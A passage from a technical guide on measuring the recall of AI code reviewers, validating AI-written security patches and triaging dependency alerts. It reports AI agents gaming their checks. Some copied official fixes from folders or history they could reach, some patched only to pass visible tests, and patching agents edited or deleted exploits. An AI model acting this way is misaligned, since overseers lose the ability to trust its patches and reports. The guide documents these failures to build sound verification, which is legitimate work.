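Each list should contain only confirmed vulnerabilities, and the team has to match entries between the lists carefully. If the team misses two of the eight matches because the reviewers described the same flaws differently, the estimate rises to 27. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which discusses using the method to count links in a computer-checked proof, compares such errors to the "ghost" animals that biologists create when they misread a genetic sample and count one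 animal as two.

The formula also assumes that a flaw found in one review is no more likely than any other flaw to be found in the other review. This is rarely true of code, because some flaws are easier than others for any reviewer to find. Suppose the month really had 30 vulnerable changes, and 10 of them had flaws that neither reviewer could recognise. Both lists would come from the other 20, the overlap could still be eight, and the formula would still give 20. The tool's true recall would be 16 out of 30, or 53%, but the calculation would not show the error.

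Such blind spots are common in AI tools. Neef and colleagues tested six models on a WordPress plugin with a known flaw, using five prompts and three attempts per prompt, and all 90 attempts missed it. The plugin sanitizes a visitor's input and then alters it in a way that makes it dangerous again. The models that examined the line ruled out an attack because of the sanitizing step. In the wolfSSL test, every tool missed 21 of the 64 vulnerabilities.

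The wolfSSL results also show that the formula can underestimate the total. The researchers' tool, run with two different models, found 35 of the 64 vulnerabilities. Together, the three competing tools found somewhere between 22 and 40, including eight that the researchers' tool missed. Across that range, the formula would estimate a total of between 44 and 55, well short of 64.

Capture-recapture estimates can also be too low when the reviewers are human. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on inspections by NASA software professionals, using documents with known defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates and attribute them to assumptions that software development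 does not fully meet.

A second reviewer that works differently from the tool reduces the bias. Li and colleagues found substantial overlap between the vulnerabilities that Codex and Claude Code detected, so two AI agents are a poor pair. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied the same mathematics to missing log entries. When two logs lost entries in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 usable test runs. Adding a different kind of record, the system's final state, raised this to 269. For code, the second reviewer could be a person who has not seen the tool's comments, or a program that attacks the running software. Even then, the team should treat the result as an upper bound on the tool's recall, unless the second reviewer specialises in flaws that the tool ignores, in which case the overlap will be small and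 the estimated total too high.

### Tracing vulnerabilities discovered later

Some vulnerabilities eventually come to light through customers, paid testers or attacks. The team then searches the code's history for the change that introduced the vulnerability and looks up what the tool concluded about that change. If the code was safe at the time and a later change elsewhere made it exploitable, the team looks up the later change instead. The vulnerability counts as the tool's miss if the tool cleared the change, but not if the tool never reviewed it or if a person dismissed the tool's warning.

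These are real vulnerabilities in the team's own code, which makes them the most persuasive evidence, but there are too few of them and they are discovered late. Suppose each hidden flaw has a 5% chance of coming to light in any given month. After a year, the example team's tool has cleared 48 vulnerable changes, and the team knows about roughly 13 of them. The tool has also correctly flagged 192, so its apparent recall is 192 out of 205, or 94%, while its true recall is 80%.

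The delay also makes recent reviews look better than old ones. In the same example, nearly two of January's four misses will have surfaced by the end of December, but only 0.2 of December's four. A team that compares the two months will think its tool has become much better. It can avoid this error by comparing reviews at the same age, for instance by counting only the misses that surface within six months of each review.

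Waiting longer doesn't remove the undercount. Wu and colleagues note that even their list of 64 omits bugs that wolfSSL's developers fixed without announcing them. If outside researchers look for flaws with the same AI models that the team uses for review, flaws those models cannot recognise will also go uncounted. Later discoveries can therefore prove that recall is lower than the team believed, but a lack of them is only weak evidence that recall is high.

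Tracing is most useful for finding out why the tool missed a vulnerability. Wu and colleagues also tested their tool on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, in which people later found 21 vulnerabilities. The tool searches the code for suspicious places, and an AI model then judges them. Only five of the 21 vulnerabilities reached the model, so a better model would not have caught the other 16. The search missed 14 of those, eight of them because the tool had no rule for that type of flaw, and an automatic filter discarded the other two.

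### Different answers from the same tool

An AI tool may give different results each time it checks the same code, unlike a traditional static analyser. Wu and colleagues scanned the old version of Pillow ten times with the same model and settings. Each run reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws, but the ten runs together flagged 243 different places in the code, only 56 of which appeared in every run. On average, three runs found 76% of the 243 places and five runs found 86%.

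Those were unconfirmed suspicions, and repeating the run added fewer real vulnerabilities. A typical run reported one of the 21 vulnerabilities that people later found, and all ten runs together reported four.

AI tools may report real flaws more consistently across repeated runs than doubtful ones. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude five times each on small JavaScript programs. Of the findings that matched those of Snyk's static analyser, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of the other findings, 14% appeared in all five runs and half appeared only once. The study used this analyser, which Snyk sells, as its answer key, so the unmatched findings are not necessarily wrong. Consistent findings can also be wrong, as all 25 runs on one program reported a database attack in code that never contacts a database.

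Recall also varies between identical runs. In the tests by Neef and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 detected the known vulnerability in 55%, 70% and 65% of cases in three identical rounds. Results from newer models still vary. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes a system for finding flaws in the firmware and chip designs that other security depends on. Five scans with Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged nine findings each after review, give or take 2.5, and the researchers concluded that a single run covers only part of what the system can find.

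Whether extra runs are worth paying for depends on whether the tool misses the same flaws each time. A recall of 80% could mean that each run has an independent 80% chance of catching each flaw. Three runs would then catch 99% of flaws if the team acted on a warning from any of them. It could also mean that the tool always catches the same 80% of flaws, in which case three runs would still catch 80%. Real tools are somewhere in between, and the Pillow results are closer to the second case.

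Running a tool several times on the same planted flaws shows how its recall changes with the number of passes. *HoF-Bench* (2026) made four passes over 95 known vulnerabilities and calculated how many a given number of passes would find on average, using every possible selection of passes so that their order did not matter. The recall to report is the one for the number of passes the tool makes in everyday use. If one pass catches 40 of the 50 planted flaws and three passes catch 45, the tool's recall for a team that reviews each change once is 80%, not 90%.

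Variation between runs also lets authors resubmit a vulnerable change until the tool clears it. If the tool catches a flaw 80% of the time and each run is independent, an author who makes trivial edits between submissions has a 49% chance of at least one clearance in three attempts. A later clearance should therefore not cancel an earlier warning unless someone has established why the result changed.

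Agreement between runs doesn't show whether the test included enough flaws. Rajan reported 82.7% recall for the system, with a margin of 0.6 points, based on three runs on the same 100 vulnerable samples. The 95% interval that accounts for the choice of samples is about 74% to 89%. Similarly, testing a tool five times on 50 planted flaws produces 250 results, but the interval must still be based on a sample of 50.

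### Reporting recall

A recall figure should be broken down by type of vulnerability and reported with its uncertainty interval, the estimation method, the number of passes, and the tool and model versions. In the Snyk test, every configuration of Claude found all the known database and command injections, but only about half of the path traversal flaws (which let an attacker read files outside a permitted folder) and between 8% and 48% of the missing limits on resource use.

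The example team's 50 planted flaws might break down like this:

| Type of flaw | Caught in one pass | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| Path traversal | 12 of 15 | 80% | 55% to 93% |
| Missing access check | 9 of 15 | 60% | 36% to 80% |
| All planted flaws | 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |

The overall recall of 80% depends on the mix of flaws the team planted. If 60% of the team's past vulnerabilities were missing access checks and the rest were split evenly between the other two types, recall weighted by that mix would be 71%. The shop's invoice flaw was a missing access check, so the row for that type is more relevant to the shop than the total.

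Planting flaws is the easiest way to estimate how often the tool catches each type, but the team should keep checking the results against flaws found later. If the team discovers three injection flaws that the tool missed within a few months, the planted ones were probably too easy. The team should then lower its estimate of how often the tool catches injection flaws and add those three to the next test.

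## Checking that a patch works

AI tools now write patches that nearly always stop the attack in the vulnerability report, but a large share of those patches are still wrong. Some leave another way to exploit the flaw, and others break something that customers use, so a team has to check for these problems as well as the reported attack. The table applies seven checks, in order, to the online shop's invoice flaw, which let any logged-in customer download another customer's invoice.

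| Check | For the invoice patch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the exploit on the old code | Log in as one customer and download another's invoice | Flaws that appear only occasionally |
| 2. Run the same exploit on the patched code | The shop refuses the download | Every other attack |
| 3. Try variants and other routes | Request the invoice through the mobile app and the bulk download | Routes that nobody thought to try |
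| 4. Run the existing tests | Login, checkout and the invoice page still work | Uses without a test, such as the accountants' monthly downloads |
| 5. Compare behaviour on valid inputs | Replay a month of legitimate requests on both versions | Uses that did not occur that month |
| 6. Inspect whether the cause is gone | Find where the code checks ownership and whether every route goes through it | Whatever the reader misunderstands about the code |
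| 7. Have someone other than the author judge the result | A developer who did not write the patch reads it alongside the earlier results | Mistakes that author and judge share |

Software can do the first five once someone has written the tests, so people only need to read patches that have passed them.

### Reproducing the exploit

An exploit is an input or a short program that uses a vulnerability. It has to work on the old code first, because otherwise its failure on the patched code doesn't show that the patch works.

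The first run also stops the tool's false alarms from turning into needless patches. If nobody can make the supposed attack work, the finding should go to a person instead. This should happen with few real vulnerabilities. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that must build a working exploit before it starts on a patch. The system failed to build one for only two of 101 known vulnerabilities, although the researchers had told it where in the code to look.

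Their system allows three results for each run: reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. If the patched shop fails to start, the request for a stranger's invoice will fail too, and a test with only two results will record the vulnerability as fixed. Flaws that depend on timing need repeated runs. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) ran every exploit ten times and accepted a patch only if no run caused a crash.

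Wu and colleagues added a run of the exploit with the patch removed. If the exploit works again, the patch was what stopped it, rather than a changed setting or a broken test. All 23 of their AI-written patches passed, but the AI agent reported those results itself and the researchers did not rerun the exploits. A separate program should run the exploits and save its output with the hash of the revision it tested, because the audit log will need both.

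### Other ways to the same flaw

The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a target folder. An archive can contain a file named "../escape.txt", where the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the library would write that file outside the target folder. In 2016 its developers added a check that the file's full path began with the target folder's path, which stopped the reported attack. However, the check only compared characters. If the target was /tmp/x/target, the path of a file in the neighbouring folder /tmp/x/target_EVIL began with the same characters, so the check allowed it. The developers closed this gap in 2025 by requiring a slash after the folder's name. A test that only replayed the reported attack would have passed after either fix.

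Iranmanesh and colleagues designed their system for cases like this. One AI agent writes a patch, another attacks it, and each successful attack becomes a test that the next version must pass. In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent found a new exploit for a patch that had already stopped the original one. Some of these exploits may be slight variations on one attack, because the researchers did not automatically check that each was different. The agents also ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. But all the new exploits worked, and a team that stopped after the second check would have accepted all 41 patches.

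Patches from stronger models can also miss variants of an exploit. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on patching 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. It created variants of each exploit by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically altered inputs. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original exploit in 97% of cases but stopped every variant in only 82%. Fuzzing that stayed close to the original exploit produced the most variants, with a median of 33 new ones per vulnerability in ten minutes, compared with four for general fuzzing in the same time.

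Fuzzing works best on flaws that make a program crash. Returning the wrong invoice doesn't crash the shop's software, so someone has to list by hand every page, app and scheduled job that can return an invoice.

### Keeping intended behaviour

A patch can stop every attack but also reject valid input. PHP's range() function, which lists the values between two endpoints, used to crash if one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list. Le and colleagues compare two patches for this bug. One makes range() return an error whenever it would otherwise treat a non-text value as text. It stops the crash and passes all of PHP's older tests, but it also rejects range(9.9, '0'), a mixture of number and text that PHP is supposed to accept. The other patch, written by PHP's developers, still accepts this mixture, and the developers added a test for it.

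Le and colleagues collected 112 bugs for which developers had written a new test along with the fix. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the exploit in 90% of cases and passed the projects' older tests in 95%, but passed the developers' new tests in only 61%. A third of the patches that stopped the exploit failed the new tests. Not all of these are bad, because the new tests also enforce design choices that a sound patch might not share. Even so, the older tests barely helped to tell good patches from bad ones.

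A team with a new vulnerability has no such test to reuse, so someone should write tests for the legitimate uses closest to the flaw before reading the patch. For the shop, the test would check that an accountant can still download a customer's invoice.

Comparing outputs can catch changes that nobody wrote a test for. Shen and colleagues ran valid inputs through each AI-patched program and a correctly patched one, and required the same output from both. Codex's success rate fell from 82% to 59% when patches had to pass this comparison and the projects' own tests as well as stop all the variants. One agent had prevented a crash in nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, by deleting the code that reads details of encrypted connections. The comparison also raised few false alarms. Eighteen of Codex's patches failed only this check, and the researchers found that all 18 were wrong when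 they read them.

In practice, a team has no correctly patched program to compare with its own. It can compare the patched program with the old version instead and have a person review each difference, since even a correct patch will produce some intended differences. Sometimes another program that does the same job can serve as the reference. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* describes how the company's engineers had an AI agent compare cryptographic libraries with one another, which exposed several errors.

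These comparisons don't look for new vulnerabilities, so the patch also needs the same security review as any other change. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, used static analysers to compare fixes for more than 20,000 reported issues, most of them unrelated to security. Fixes by Llama 3.3, now an old model, added 185 vulnerabilities, while the developers' own fixes added 20.

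### Removing the cause

A program often crashes in a different place from the mistake that caused the crash. The programming language mruby translates a program into simpler instructions, then runs them. When a call passes 15 or more values, the translator should bundle them into a list. One limit in the translator was off by one, so it sometimes left 15 values unbundled, and the part that runs the instructions then read memory out of bounds. The developers corrected the limit. Shen and colleagues report that an AI agent left the limit unchanged and added a check where the program crashed. The check stopped the reported exploit, but a similar operation still triggered the flaw, and some calls that did not crash still used the wrong values.

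The most common failure in the study was a patch that only added an incomplete local check near the crash. This was true of 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original exploit but failed later validation.

A reviewer can judge whether a patch removes the cause by writing down the rule that the old code broke and looking for where the patched code enforces it. For the shop, the rule is that only an invoice's owner or an accountant may download it. If the patch enforces this only on the invoice page, the mobile app and every route that a developer adds later will need their own checks. Enforcing it in the one function that fetches invoices covers all of them.

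No automatic test can fully replace this reading. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass replayed exploits, test suites and fuzzing while the defect stays reachable by another path. Shen and colleagues read the Codex patches that had passed all their automatic checks and found that 7% left part of the cause in place.

### A judge who did not write the patch

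A person, or at least a different tool, should review an AI-written patch, because the tool that wrote it will probably repeat any mistake it made in interpreting the code. Tim Jarrett of the security firm Veracode expects some automated review to be unavoidable because AI agents produce so much code, but he would rather the tool that wrote the code did not review it (CyberScoop, *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*).

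An AI judge is more useful if it specifies what a correct fix must do before it sees the patch. In *Abstain and Validate* (2025), a model first writes a specification from the bug report and the original code. A second call to the model then compares the patch with that specification, so a plausible patch is less likely to influence the standard used to judge it. The system also uses ordinary tests, and teams should do the same, because Rajan found that AI reviewers can be poor at recognising repaired code.

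Human judges have biases as well. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 people, 111 of them master's students, to choose between two AI-written patches for each of four vulnerabilities. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one of the two patches. Some participants switched to that patch, but most ignored the information. Apart from correctness, participants favoured patches that had a clear explanation of the fix and looked easy to install.

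A team can correct for a judge's bias about who wrote a patch by hiding the author's identity. The judge's preference for clear explanations is harder to correct, because an AI tool can write a clear explanation of a wrong patch. The judge should look at the test results and the code before reading the author's explanation.

### Hiding some tests from the patch writer

If the patch writer can see every test, it may produce a patch that passes those tests and does little else. Le and colleagues measured this with Claude Sonnet 4.0 on 62 bugs in Go programs. When they showed the model the exploit's source code, the share of patches that stopped the exploit rose from 69% to 95%. The share that passed the developers' tests, which the model never saw, rose only from 42% to 48%.

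Hidden tests also show how much a repair process has achieved. Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote 324 exploits that the official fixes stop and hid them from the agents. Patches written in a single pass stopped 78% of these exploits on average. Rounds of attack and repair raised that to 85%, and raised the cost per vulnerability from $0.45 to $2.09. The extra rounds were worth paying for, but a team that judged the patches only by the attacks used in those rounds would have thought nearly all of them were complete.

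For the invoice flaw, the patch writer could receive the customer's report and the exploit for the invoice page, while the exploit for the mobile app stays hidden. The patch writer should still know the full requirement, including the accountants' access, because only tests are meant to be hidden. If a hidden test fails, the team can tell the patch writer which requirement the patch broke without revealing the test. Once the patch writer has seen a hidden test, someone has to write a new one to replace it.

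Hidden tests must be stored where the patch writer cannot read them. In an early version of Le and colleagues' set-up, an AI agent had access to a folder containing the official fix and produced an identical patch. Other agents found official fixes on the web or in the project's history. A new vulnerability has no official fix yet, but an agent could find hidden tests in the same repository just as easily. The patch writer must also be unable to change the tests it can see. Iranmanesh and colleagues' system restores any exploit that the patching agent edits or deletes.

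Storing hidden tests separately can lead to edit conflicts. AI agents often add their own tests, and these can conflict with a hidden test that the team later inserts into the same file. Le and colleagues saw such conflicts in as many as 32% of cases in one full run, and their system at first counted them as failed patches. A team should count these cases as inconclusive and rerun the test on a clean copy of the file.

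### The FLAWED study

In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"), a large test of AI-written patches, and it revised its summary in October. According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the test used six recent vulnerabilities, in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI.

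ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts per vulnerability, 20 for every combination of three working environments and nine prompts, some of which contained deliberately wrong information. This produced 6,480 patches, of which the researchers excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

| Outcome | Share of the remaining 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
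| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Nearly all of the last group failed to fix the flaw. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* divides the group into 49.3% that left at least one way to exploit the flaw, 2.3% that fixed it but added a new one, and 2.2% that left it exploitable and also added a new one. An older study cited in *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) found that about 7% of security patches in general were incomplete and 5% added a new flaw. The AI-written patches were therefore about as likely to add a flaw but far more likely to leave the original one exploitable, though they were tested on unusually hard vulnerabilities.

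When the prompt gave correct guidance about the vulnerability and its fix, 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% when the guidance was wrong. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, reports a "fix-success rate" from the August paper of 65.0% with accurate guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance. This rate apparently includes fixes that changed other behaviour, which would explain why 65.0% is higher than 31%. However, the 15% and 15.2% look like the same figure. If that figure also includes fixes that changed other behaviour, the share of clean patches with wrong guidance was even lower.

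On either reading, wrong guidance is worse than none, so a team should have someone confirm its scanner's explanation of a flaw before sending it to the patch writer.

### Fragile fixes and the Spring AI case

Underhill reports that 37.5% of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile, meaning that they blocked the way to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. If clean fixes were as fragile as the rest, only about 16% of all the patches were both clean and not fragile.

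1Password's example is a flaw in Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications in Java. The flaw let an attacker run code on the server without logging in, because user text could reach a component that evaluates expressions. Such components are meant for small calculations and comparisons, but this one could also run far more dangerous instructions.

Suppose an application searches its documents by putting a user's search term between quotation marks inside an expression, which an evaluator then runs. An attacker types a quotation mark to end the search term early, then adds an instruction that starts a program on the server. The evaluator runs that instruction too. Both models often dealt with this kind of attack by escaping selected characters, which means marking them so that the evaluator treats them as ordinary text. The attacker's quotation mark then no longer ends the search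 term, and the exploit fails.

The patch works only if the list of characters is complete and all user input goes through the escaping step. If another special character ends the search term, or a developer later adds a second search page and forgets the escaping, the attacker can run programs again. The correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one that can compare values but cannot start programs. An attacker who gets an instruction through to it can then cause an error at worst.

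A test can distinguish the two patches by skipping the escaping and giving the malicious instruction directly to the evaluator. With the fragile patch, the program starts. This test is useful for any patch that filters input, because it shows what an attacker could do if the filter failed. Filtering may still be the right emergency measure when replacing the component would take weeks, as long as the team records that the cause remains and sets a date for removing it.

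### How far to trust the FLAWED figures

The 26% shouldn't be read as a general success rate for AI patches, because the researchers deliberately chose vulnerabilities whose official fixes touched several files, functions or code paths. It is weak evidence about a two-line patch like the shop's. Success also varied greatly among the six vulnerabilities, so even thousands of patches are a poor guide to a seventh. The average depends on how many of the prompts contained wrong information, so the 31% is more relevant to a team that checks its diagnosis first.

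Two AI models did most of the grading in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. Both models graded every patch, the results average the two grades, and people reviewed disagreements. Averaging helps because the models differed systematically in how they graded their own work, but it doesn't correct mistakes that both made. The true success rate is below 26% if both overlooked a remaining way to exploit the code, and higher if both objected to harmless changes.

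The models also worked with default tool settings and cost limits. In response to the study, Anthropic said that the industry now generates patches faster than it can verify them, and that verification should rely on running the code rather than inspecting it, with experts as the final reviewers. 1Password acknowledges that the study's constraints may have limited the results and says stronger verification should be studied next. CyberScoop adds that the study did not include newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

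The general finding stands, though these are fair objections to the exact figure. In PatchBench, the agents could run the exploit as they worked, and grading was based on execution. The best agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, still failed on 41% of the tasks. The tasks were also difficult by design, because Shen and colleagues picked vulnerabilities whose cause was away from where the program crashed.

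1Password has released its software, so teams can run it on vulnerabilities they have already fixed and compare the AI's patches with their own. In the study, an attempt with automatic validation cost between two and three dollars, excluding the work of confirming that a patch is right, which is likely to cost a team much more.

### The AI Cyber Challenge and what followed

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2023 to 2025, already had a problem with patches that passed their tests but were wrong. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs. The programs contained 63 known vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had planted. A correct patch earned up to six points and a working exploit up to two, because a patch saves developers more work.

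Team Atlanta won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge with 393 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219 and Theori with 211. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the gap to reliability, since several systems broke down partway through. It puts the accuracy of submitted patches at 84% for Team Atlanta, 79% for Trail of Bits and 32% for Theori, whose errors came mostly in bursts on one or two programs. Team Atlanta's own account, *ATLANTIS* (2025), reports a weaker result. Its system submitted patches that passed its tests for 42 vulnerabilities, and the organisers credited 31. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several exploits, fuzz the patched program or have a model criticise the patch.

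Zhang and colleagues also ran Claude Code, with a model from early 2025, on the same 63 vulnerabilities. It fixed 33 of them. Its patches passed every automatic check in 53 cases, but experts judged 20 of those patches (38%) to be wrong.

Team Atlanta repeated this test in February 2026 with ten combinations of newer models and agents, and read all 630 patches by hand. The team's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best combination fixed about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities. About 20% of its test-passing patches were wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest combination. The most common faults among the 145 wrong patches were changing normal behaviour (55), treating the symptom (38) and using checks that were too weak (28). Some patches to the network analyser Wireshark repeated the original mistake of trusting a packet length that the attacker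 supplies.

The team then had a model choose among patches that different agents had written for the same flaw. Overall, the chosen patches were at least as good as the best single agent's, probably because a clumsy patch is easier to spot next to a good one. Three candidates were usually enough. If every candidate is wrong, the chosen one will be too, so it still needs the other checks.

General-purpose agents have since overtaken the competition's specialised systems. Shen and colleagues ran the top three of those systems on newer models. The best of them, Team Atlanta's, solved 48% of the PatchBench tasks, while Codex solved 59%.

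The example team's tool finds 16 real vulnerabilities a month. If an AI wrote a patch for each, and one in five of the patches that passed the automatic tests were wrong, about three wrong patches a month would reach the people who do the last two checks. Staged release can limit the damage from a patch that breaks something, because the fault will appear on a small share of systems first. It won't reveal a patch that fails to fix the vulnerability, because the shop will appear to work normally until an attacker tries another way to exploit it.

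## Checking dependency updates and alerts

When a flaw is in somebody else's code, the patch usually arrives as a new version of a dependency, which is outside software that a product needs to run. The online shop's developers wrote the code that decides who may see an invoice, but they use other people's code to create the PDF, encrypt the connection and query the database, because writing it themselves would take years. Those packages have dependencies of their own. According to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026), a modern JavaScript application pulls in hundreds or thousands of packages this way, and its developers never see most of them.

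Nobody can read all the code in a product's dependencies, so the team may ask an AI tool whether a known vulnerability in a dependency affects the product, whether a new version is safe to install, and whether a package is malicious or doesn't exist.

### Whether a known vulnerability affects the product

Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities receive a number in a shared catalogue called CVE. A scanner compares the product's list of dependencies with the catalogue and raises an alert when a name and version match. A match shows that the vulnerable code is present, but an attacker may not be able to exploit it. Suppose the shop's PDF library has a flaw in the function that reads PDFs. The shop only creates PDFs, so an attacker can't make it read a malicious one.

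Reachability analysis checks whether the product's own code can reach the vulnerable function. The analyst identifies that function, builds a call graph (a map of which functions call which) and looks for a path to it from the product's code. If there is one, the analyst still has to check whether an attacker's data can travel along it and whether the product's settings allow it. For example, the database MongoDB includes a vulnerable version of the compression library Brotli and has code that could use it, but the default settings select other compression methods. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes MongoDB as not affected.

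In *VEX-Bench*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) had experts judge 75 cases in which a popular open-source project had a dependency with a known vulnerability. The project was affected in only 22 cases. OSV-Scanner, a widely used scanner, raised 62 alerts, but only 17 were right, and it missed the other five affected cases. On the 30 cases written in Go, turning on the scanner's reachability analysis cut the false alarms from 22 to 15 but also dismissed one of the seven real problems.

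AI agents did much better. GPT-5.5 gave the right answer in 89% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 88%, for about a dollar or less per case, while a human expert needed roughly half an hour. But GPT-5.5 wrongly cleared about six of the 22 affected projects, and about one in ten of its "not affected" verdicts was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly cleared about three, so a team that closes alerts based only on the tool's verdict would be safer with Claude Opus 4.6, despite its slightly lower accuracy.

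Newer models did worse on a harder test by Barsch and colleagues, which used programs in C and C++. Claude Opus 5.5, working alone, recognised only 54% of the exploitable cases. The researchers read 96 of the agents' assessments to find out what had gone wrong. In nine of the 32 assessments of affected programs, the agent had examined a newer copy of the source code, in which the flaw was already fixed, and concluded that the program was safe. In 37 of the 96, the agent treated a lack of evidence as support for its conclusion.

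Review by AI models is only a partial safeguard. Working alone, the open model Qwen 3.8 recognised 57% of the exploitable cases. This rose to 80% after four models, including Qwen 3.8 itself, checked its evidence and sent back comments. But in the nine assessments based on the wrong copy, all 28 reports from the checking models agreed with the verdict. A simple program could have caught this mistake by comparing the version the agent examined with the version the product uses.

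### Recording "not affected"

After a "not affected" verdict, nobody has a reason to look at the alert again, but the verdict can become wrong even if the dependency doesn't change. If the shop later lets suppliers upload invoices as PDFs, its code will start to call the function that reads them, while the alert about that function stays closed.

The standard format for these verdicts is VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), which customers' software can read automatically. A VEX statement names a product, a vulnerability and one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. For "not affected", the US cybersecurity agency CISA has published five standard justifications:

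- the component is not in the product;
- the component is there but the vulnerable code is not;
- the product never runs the vulnerable code;
- an attacker cannot control the vulnerable code;
- the product already has protections that stop the attack.

The shop's statement about the PDF flaw could look like this, with two entries that the team adds for its own use.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Product | Shop website, with the hash of the release |
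| Vulnerability | The flaw's CVE number, in version 4.2.0 of the PDF library |
| Status | Not affected |
| Justification | The product never runs the vulnerable code |
| Explanation | The shop creates PDFs but never reads them |
| Evidence (added) | The call graph for this release and the three places in the code that use the library |
| Expiry (added) | Any change to those three places, any new use of the library, any new version of it, or 90 days |

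The standard justification alone is not enough to set the expiry condition. Shi and colleagues reviewed five cases in which GPT-5.5 answered that an attack required a particular configuration, while experts had labelled the code unreachable. In four of them, both explanations were true because the vulnerable component was off by default but could be turned on by changing a setting. A team that recorded only "unreachable" would watch for new code and miss a change to that setting.

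If the tool can't produce evidence, the status should stay "under investigation". The team should also have a program check the expiry conditions on every change, because people are likely to forget them.

### Updating quickly and waiting

Security teams used to worry mainly about old dependencies, which collect known vulnerabilities, and the remedy was to update as soon as possible. Attackers now exploit that habit. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes how, in September 2025, an attacker tricked one developer into giving up a password and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other JavaScript packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The registry (the public site that distributes the packages) removed them after about two hours. Datadog reports that it took about three hours to discover a similar attack on the package axios. It also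 found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

During a waiting period, often called a cooldown, a team delays adopting new releases while other people examine them. GitHub's update bot, Dependabot, now waits at least three days before proposing routine updates but does not delay security updates. Datadog calculates that a 12-hour cooldown would have been enough to block the axios attack, though it gives one week as the usual advice.

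GitHub supports its choice of three days with a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026, and waiting could have stopped most of them. The review is good evidence about attacks that are discovered quickly, but it can't show how many malicious releases stay hidden for longer, because it includes only attacks that were found and reported. GitHub accepts that waiting does little against a backdoor that lies dormant. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, calls waiting probably the best defence available but notes that it relies on the hope that the attack will be "spotted by someone else". That hope is reasonable because automated scanners and researchers examine new packages whether or not customers install them.

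Waiting is also risky when a routine update contains an unannounced security fix, as has happened with wolfSSL, because attackers can study the fix before the team installs it.

A workable rule is to hold each update for seven days unless an independent advisory database lists it as the fix for a vulnerability that affects the product or that the team has not yet ruled out. Release notes aren't enough to skip the wait, because an attacker who controls a package can call any release an urgent security fix.

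**An urgent fix.** On Monday morning, the shop learns from an advisory that its login library accepts forged logins and that version 5.1.3, published an hour earlier, fixes this. Every customer's login goes through the vulnerable function, so the shop can't wait a week. The team installs exactly that version on an isolated machine, with install scripts (commands a package runs during installation) turned off. A developer compares it with version 5.1.2 and finds 30 changed lines, all in the login check. The tests pass, a person approves the update, and the release begins that afternoon. If the comparison had shown a new install script or a connection to an unfamiliar server, the team would have stopped and looked for another way to protect logins.

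**A routine update.** On Tuesday at 14:00, an attacker with a stolen password publishes version 2.8.0 of the shop's date-formatting library, and the registry removes it at 17:00. Without a waiting period, a bot could propose the update within minutes, and the malicious install script would run on the shop's test machine before any reviewer read the change. With the waiting period, the bot never proposes version 2.8.0. The shop gets the next genuine version a week late, which does almost no harm.

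The package manager, which downloads and installs packages, should also enforce the waiting period, because developers and coding agents can install a package without going through the bot. JavaScript's npm has had a setting for this since February 2026, and its rivals Yarn and pnpm since September 2025. Another update bot, Renovate, now includes a three-day wait for npm packages in its recommended settings, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). An urgent fix needs an exception to the package manager's wait, and the exception should cover one exact version, not the whole package.

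### Detecting malicious packages

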